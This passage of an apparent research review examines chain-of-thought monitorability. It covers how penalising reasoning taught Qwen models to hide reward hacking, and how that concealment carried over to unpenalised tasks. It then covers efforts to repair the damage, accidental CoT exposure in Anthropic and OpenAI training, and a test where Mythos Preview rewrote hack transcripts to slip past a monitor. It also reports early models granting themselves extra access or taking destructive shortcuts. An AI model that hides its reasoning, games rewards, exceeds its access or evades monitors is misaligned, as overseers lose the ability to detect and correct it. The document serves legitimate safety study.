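Following other training with instruction-following training may be an alternative to penalising the CoT. Xiong and colleagues trained models for 600 steps on the other types of data and then for 600 on instruction following. The peak score was 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the smaller model, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 for models trained for 800 steps without instruction following. The longer training may explain part of the difference, and the experiment did not include models whose CoT had already been damaged by a penalty.

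### Concealment on tasks without a penalty

Limiting a penalty to a few tasks would limit the damage only if the model didn't carry over what it learned to other tasks. Researchers tested this with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions that contained leaked information, such as faulty scores from a grader or the answer the user believed. The instructions were to ignore the leak, but the reward favoured the answer it pointed to. A language model penalised chains of thought that revealed that the leak had been used.

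The researchers trained the model on three of four question sets at a time, along with 800 ordinary questions, and tested it on the remaining set, with four random seeds. They also tested it on medical questions in which the user held a dangerous false belief.

On the training tasks, the models chose the rewarded answer nearly every time, and the monitor flagged almost none of the reasoning. Qwen3-4B kept hacking on unseen questions, including the medical ones, and detection stayed near zero. However, the published curves for these tests show only the clearest of the four runs, so they show that concealment can spread, but not how often or how strongly on average.

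The leaks in training appeared between special markers, which the model might have learned to treat as a cue. When the researchers put the leaks in ordinary sentences instead, Qwen3-8B still concealed its hacking on two of the four held-out sets, though less strongly. It didn't conceal its hacking on the questions about users' beliefs, and the results on the remaining set diverged.

Penalising only the summary that followed the CoT also led to hidden hacking on unseen tasks. Anwar and colleagues list this kind of spread among the known ways training can make a CoT less informative.

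The penalty in this experiment lasted throughout training, and the hacks didn't require any reasoning. The effects of a brief penalty might spread less to other tasks, and concealment might transfer less easily when the plan is complicated. Still, a developer who penalised the CoT on a tenth of the tasks couldn't assume that the CoT on other tasks was unaffected, and would have to test it there.

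### Whether the damage fades or can be repaired

A search found no study that removed a chain-of-thought penalty and then checked whether concealment faded with further training. The evidence on recovery comes from deliberate efforts to repair the damage.

The main example is the repair by Anwar and colleagues described earlier. They had trained three models under a monitor penalty and chosen the one that hacked most. They tried the repair with and without a limit on how far the model can change which outputs follow from a given CoT. The figures given earlier came from the version with the limit.

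| | Before repair | Repair with the limit | Repair without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attempts that hack** | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| **Attempts that solve the problem** | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| **Hacks the monitor catches** | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| **Other attempts wrongly flagged** | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

The version without the limit has the higher detection rate but is the worse repair. It neither hacks nor solves the problem in about two thirds of its attempts, and only 23% of the monitor's flags are correct, compared with 77% for the version with the limit.

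Even the better version recovered less than half of what the penalty had removed. A similar monitor caught more than 90% of the hacks in models trained on the same kind of problem without a penalty.

A further test suggests that the repair didn't remove the model's ability to conceal. Anwar and colleagues gave the repaired model's CoTs to the unrepaired model, which solved 47.6% of the problems with them, compared with 12.0% using its own. When they gave the unrepaired model's CoTs to the repaired model, it solved only 10.8%. So the repaired model had mainly learned to write different reasoning, which the unrepaired model could already turn into correct code. The repaired model probably still turned much of the old, innocent-looking reasoning into hacks. Later training might bring that reasoning back, and Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the repair would survive further training or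 renewed pressure to evade a monitor.

Repair was more successful on GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, but penalties had not caused the damage to its CoT. In one case, the model had been trained with another team's recipe on documents about concealing product defects and about a monitor that read its reasoning. It then denied known defects in 55.6% of the relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 39.5% of the denials. After repair, it denied them in 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1%. In the other case, training for shorter CoTs had removed useful detail, and repair restored about 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions. These results make it plausible that repair works in larger models, but they don't show that it can undo the effects of a penalty there.

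Preventing the damage may work better than repairing it. In their first paper, Anwar and colleagues added a similar reward for informative reasoning while the monitor's penalty was still on. On the Python problems, the model hacked in 12% of attempts and solved 71%. Both results are much better than those after the later repair, though the two evaluations differ. The reward helped less on the Lean task, where the model still hacked in 26% of attempts and the monitor was right only about half the time.

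None of this would justify damaging a CoT on purpose and planning to repair it later. The repair needs no labelled hacks, but Anwar and colleagues used known hacks to choose how tightly to limit changes to the model. A slightly looser limit raised the false alarm rate on attempts that weren't hacks from 3.9% to 14.9%. A developer without hidden tests would have no reliable way to choose the limit.

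Such a developer also would not know that the model needed repair. Before the repair, the model hacked in 663 of 768 test attempts, but the monitor raised only 12 flags.

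## What accidental low doses in commercial training have shown

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had accidentally let the CoT influence the reward while training some of their released models. The mistakes affected a small share of training, from about 8% of attempts down to less than 0.01%. These accidents are the closest thing to a trial of low doses on frontier models, but they make a poor experiment because the companies reported repeating the training for comparison in only one case.

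### What a grader does with a CoT

A CoT penalty comes from a monitor that looks for misbehaviour, but in these accidents the CoT reached parts of the training system that served other purposes. At OpenAI, these were graders, which are language models that read a record of an attempt and score it. At Anthropic, they were reward code and, in some cases, preference models, which predict which answers people would prefer.

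If a grader ignores the reasoning, exposing it has no effect, no matter how many attempts include it. But the grader might give higher marks for reasoning that looks careful, or lower marks to a report because the CoT shows that the model made up a source. The last case works like a CoT penalty, because a model that made up the source without writing about it in its CoT would not lose marks.

The dose therefore depends on both the share of attempts exposed and how much the CoT changed the grade. Exposing 8% of attempts to a grader that ignores the CoT is a smaller dose than exposing 0.1% to one that reacts strongly to it. The CoT's effect on the grade acts as a λ that nobody chose, and it can vary between kinds of reasoning or even favour the wrong kind.

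Redwood Research suggests testing for exposure by changing only the CoT in random attempts and seeing whether the reward changes. With enough attempts, the test could also measure how strongly the CoT affects the reward.

### Anthropic's repeated leaks

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports the largest exposure. A technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the model's reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected tasks involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and maths problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gave no percentage for them. The 8% figure applies only to Mythos Preview, though it is sometimes cited for all three models.

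Redwood Research lists two earlier mistakes of this kind. Anthropic exposed the CoT of Claude Opus 4 to oversight during training, apparently because it had not made clear internally whether avoiding this was a priority. A separate error in Opus 4.6 exposed less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Between these releases, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 system card to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the CoT. So Anthropic had stated the policy months before it released Mythos Preview but still failed to follow it.

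In August 2026 Anthropic published new estimates, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The last column below, calculated from these estimates, gives the chance that checking 100 random episodes would turn up at least one leak.

| Model | Episodes with a leak | Chance of finding one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 0.2% | 18% |
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | 5.1% | 99% |
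| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 1.4% | 76% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 0.27% | 24% |
| **Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5** | 2.7% | 94% |

The estimate for Mythos Preview is lower than the original 8%, perhaps because the new figures count only episodes that Anthropic later used for training. Mowshowitz describes all of these figures as lower bounds. Anthropic admitted that it had found more leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them.

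Redwood Research argued that an audit of 100 random samples would probably have caught the 8% error if the person checking knew to look for it. The table supports this for the larger leaks, but such an audit would usually miss the ones in Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. A developer would need to check about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of finding a leak that affects 0.01% of them.

### Whether Claude's reasoning changed

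In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It thought the error might have made the model better at reasoning without writing the reasoning down, or at not mentioning a secret while working on a task.

One result fits that concern. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote a long CoT, compared with about 0% for earlier Claude models. Other tests showed no clear change. On a similar internal test, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting. It was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret through a long conversation. When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, which suggests that it was not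 hiding useful information in the exact wording.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concluded by August that the exposure had substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, as the SHADE-Arena result reflected, although it saw no evidence that the CoT had become less faithful. If that is right, the most important finding from any of the accidents would be that exposing about 5% of episodes was enough to harm a frontier model's monitorability, even though nobody had designed the reward to punish bad thoughts.

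The SHADE-Arena result can't establish this by itself. Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessors, and a more capable model might be better at secret tasks even without pressure on its CoT. SHADE-Arena also measures whether a model can conceal a task when told to, but Ryan Greenblatt, in an appendix to Redwood Research's account, expects training against the CoT mostly to change whether a model volunteers reasoning it doesn't need to write down. A test of voluntary disclosure would be a more direct check.

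A commenter on the same account wondered whether Claude controls its CoT better on software engineering than on the kinds of task that the error affected. Harm from the leak would more naturally appear as better control on the affected tasks, but comparing tasks within one model would still avoid the problem of differing capabilities. Equal control on both wouldn't show that the leak was harmless, since the penalised Qwen models described earlier carried concealment over to tasks without a penalty.

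### OpenAI's evidence that little had changed

OpenAI found its own cases of accidental training on the CoT by building a system that detects such training automatically and scanning past runs with it. Shortly before, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently preventing this.

In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Buck Shlegeris assessed a draft of OpenAI's findings that the company had shown to Redwood staff. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, a released model, OpenAI used a grader that accidentally had access to the chain of thought on 1.5% of trajectories (complete records of attempts). OpenAI thought substantial damage to monitorability was unlikely.

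First, letting the grader see the CoT had no easily measured effect on its grades. OpenAI compared a grader that saw the CoT with versions that did not, and the grades differed no more than they did when the grader's instructions were slightly reworded.

The models' monitorability score also stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found its score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

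OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the 13 evaluations behind this score, which include 24 environments. Some change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the CoT why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. The rest ask the monitor to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

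The score, g-mean², is the monitor's detection rate multiplied by its rate of correct clearances, as in Xiong and colleagues' score. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement-learning runs, the score rose early in training and then changed little.

Shlegeris mostly agreed with OpenAI. He judged that its evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that the accident would otherwise have caused him. He thought OpenAI's checks would have caught a very large effect but might have missed a small, important one. He put the chance at about 3% that the training led the models to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or other worrying things.

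### A loss that an average would miss

Shlegeris illustrates the remaining risk with a hypothetical case in which GPT-5.4 Thinking has misaligned, power-seeking goals and mentions them in 0.1% of the affected trajectories. The grader gives those trajectories a lower score but otherwise ignores the CoT. By the end of training, the model still has these goals but has learned not to mention them, and the rest of its CoT looks the same as before.

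The pressure in this example falls on a tiny part of the training:

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

That is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 15 trajectories in a million. The review prints 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too large.

Neither of OpenAI's checks would be likely to detect the change. Even if every mention lowered the grade from the maximum to the minimum, the average grade on affected trajectories would fall by only 0.1% of that range. Shlegeris thinks that two graders that didn't see the CoT and had slightly different instructions could plausibly disagree 3% of the time. OpenAI's comparison therefore couldn't rule out a 1% effect from seeing the CoT, let alone a 0.1% effect.

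The monitorability score could also miss this damage. OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations leave many properties untested, and damage to an untested property can't lower the score. Even if one of the 24 environments tested whether the model revealed its goals, and the result fell from 0.8 to 0.4, a simple average over all 24 would fall by less than 0.02. If the model mentioned its goals once in 1,000 attempts before the damage and never after it, a test with 2,000 attempts would show a drop from about two mentions to none. Chance alone would produce such a drop fairly often.

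In this example, a CoT monitor might still work well in deployment. Shlegeris expects that if the model attempted a harmful action, its CoT would probably reveal it. But the developer would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals, and might then train later models on that model's outputs. This is a version of the critics' fear that pressure aimed at ordinary faults will remove evidence of a serious one.

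OpenAI may already know that this didn't happen. Its staff, or models searching for anomalies, may have read enough to notice something that occurs in one in 1,000 trajectories. Staff told Shlegeris that they thought the scenario was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. He adds that they might not have noticed if the model had stopped mentioning something less alarming than power-seeking goals.

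### A small share of a very large run

Whether such weak pressure could change a model depends on how much training there was. OpenAI has not disclosed this, because its computing use is commercially sensitive. Shlegeris guesses that the whole run might have contained ten trillion tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes). The table uses his guess and assumes, for illustration, an average attempt of 10,000 tokens.

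| | Share of the run | Tokens | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole run** | 100% | 10 trillion | 1 billion |
| **Affected grader used** | 1.5% | 150 billion | 15 million |
| **Grade changed in 1% of those** | 0.015% | 1.5 billion | 150,000 |
| **Marked down for revealing goals in 0.1% of those** | 0.0015% | 150 million | 15,000 |

lukemarks and colleagues used 10,000 attempts in each of their original puzzle runs, enough to make a penalised phrase almost disappear from the CoT. Even with the arithmetic corrected, the number of penalised attempts at OpenAI could be higher than that. This is why Shlegeris doesn't find the low percentage reassuring in itself.

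The puzzle runs still differ from the hypothetical case. They trained a small model on one narrow task, with the same pressure in every attempt. In the hypothetical case, 15,000 penalized attempts would be scattered among a billion others.

To compare them, Shlegeris assumes that the effect of pressure on the CoT scales linearly with the dose. Under this assumption, if the CoT's influence on the reward is one ten-thousandth as large as the reward's normal variation, 10,000 such attempts change the CoT about as much as one attempt in which the CoT accounts for all of the variation. He says the theory of simple policy-gradient training (the family of methods that includes GRPO) predicts this when each update is very small, and that he knows of no strong evidence against it. He expects the companies' training teams to know much more.

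The simplified training rule used in earlier sections has the same property. Real training could differ from it in either direction. GRPO's rescaling can make weak pressure more harmful than linear scaling predicts, while a KL term can limit how far weak pressure moves the model.

To test the effect of pressure on the CoT, OpenAI ran several experiments, all but one of which had more affected samples than any of the released models. The training did not change the properties OpenAI measured. Shlegeris finds this evidence compelling for properties such as how confident the CoT sounds. But he expects training to change some properties faster than others, and he would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties closer to rare admissions of misaligned goals.

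These experiments are the best evidence from the accidents that a low dose is safe, because they compare the results of an actual commercial exposure with those of larger, deliberate ones. They would be more useful if they measured how much the CoT changed the grades from the affected graders. Shlegeris asks for the average difference between grades given with and without the CoT, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. This would express the accidental λ in units that other researchers could use.

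How convincing this evidence is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Shlegeris says that if the undisclosed facts favour the company, the effect was probably minimal. The case for that is somewhat weaker on the published evidence alone, and it is "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who suspects that OpenAI chose which results to report. OpenAI did at least test for damage, which partly answers Bronson Schoen's complaint that companies assume there is none. It also revised its account to answer the most important questions in Shlegeris's first draft.

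### Other pressure on the same models

Researchers at Redwood doubt that the accidents are the main threat to monitorability. Greenblatt guesses that Claude models put significantly less of their reasoning in the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, largely because of Anthropic's training, but not mainly because of these accidents. He thinks Claude doesn't clearly separate its thinking from its output, so training on the output also shapes the thinking.

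A model can also inherit habits from its predecessors. Anthropic begins training a new model's behaviour by having it imitate transcripts from earlier models, which learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic also applied filters that could read the CoT to some of these transcripts, a commercial case of the fine-tuning on surviving transcripts described earlier.

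Redwood Research raises the same concern about OpenAI in its review. Shlegeris thinks it very plausible that inheritance and spillover from training on outputs each matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, and he warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on the accidental grading. A commenter suggests that imitation could teach a model that its CoT should look nice even if the earlier model was easy to monitor, but is unsure how much this matters in practice.

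Inheritance also makes it harder to use these models to compare doses. A model with few leaks of its own may have learned from the transcripts of a model with many, so ranking Anthropic's models by the share of episodes with leaks may not show whether the CoT gets less informative as that share rises.

### What the developers do now

OpenAI's main new safeguard is the automatic detector that found the accidents. Before then, OpenAI had already said it aimed to leave the CoT alone. In December 2025, it described the CoT as a private space where a model can think freely without punishment, and called on the industry to preserve monitorability for as long as possible.

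Anthropic says that, apart from the leaks and the filtered transcripts, it doesn't train against monitors that read the CoT or the model's internal activity. It also doesn't train directly against its other training monitors, its alignment audits or its deployment monitors. When one of these finds a subtle fault, staff look for the cause and build a small, fixed test that reproduces the fault. They use this test to evaluate possible fixes, and train on data separate from both the test and the monitor. They keep the original monitor out of this process so that it can serve as a held-out check. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitors' findings still influence training indirectly.

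Anthropic penalised bad behaviour in training Mythos Preview without rewarding concealment. Early versions of the model sometimes gave themselves more access than they should have or took destructive shortcuts. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this but gave no reward for finishing the job. That sets g, the extra reward for misbehaving in the earlier formulas, to zero. A model can't earn more on these tasks by secretly breaking the rules, though it still can on tasks that reward results.

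Anthropic also tested how easily a model could get past one key part of its training monitor by asking Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of reward hacks that the monitor reliably caught. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still flagged every hack often enough to raise a serious alarm. When the model could edit a transcript up to 50 times and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, detection rates for about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard on the monitor because it doesn't train against this monitor. If it did, the model would have far more than 50 chances to find what the monitor misses, although it wouldn't normally see the monitor's reasoning.

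A news summary on Webull, a trading platform, reports that Anthropic's new controls aim to reduce accidental chain-of-thought exposure to below 0.1% of episodes. That would be less than half the rate in Opus 4.8. In a run of a billion episodes, the chain of thought could still affect the reward in almost a million.
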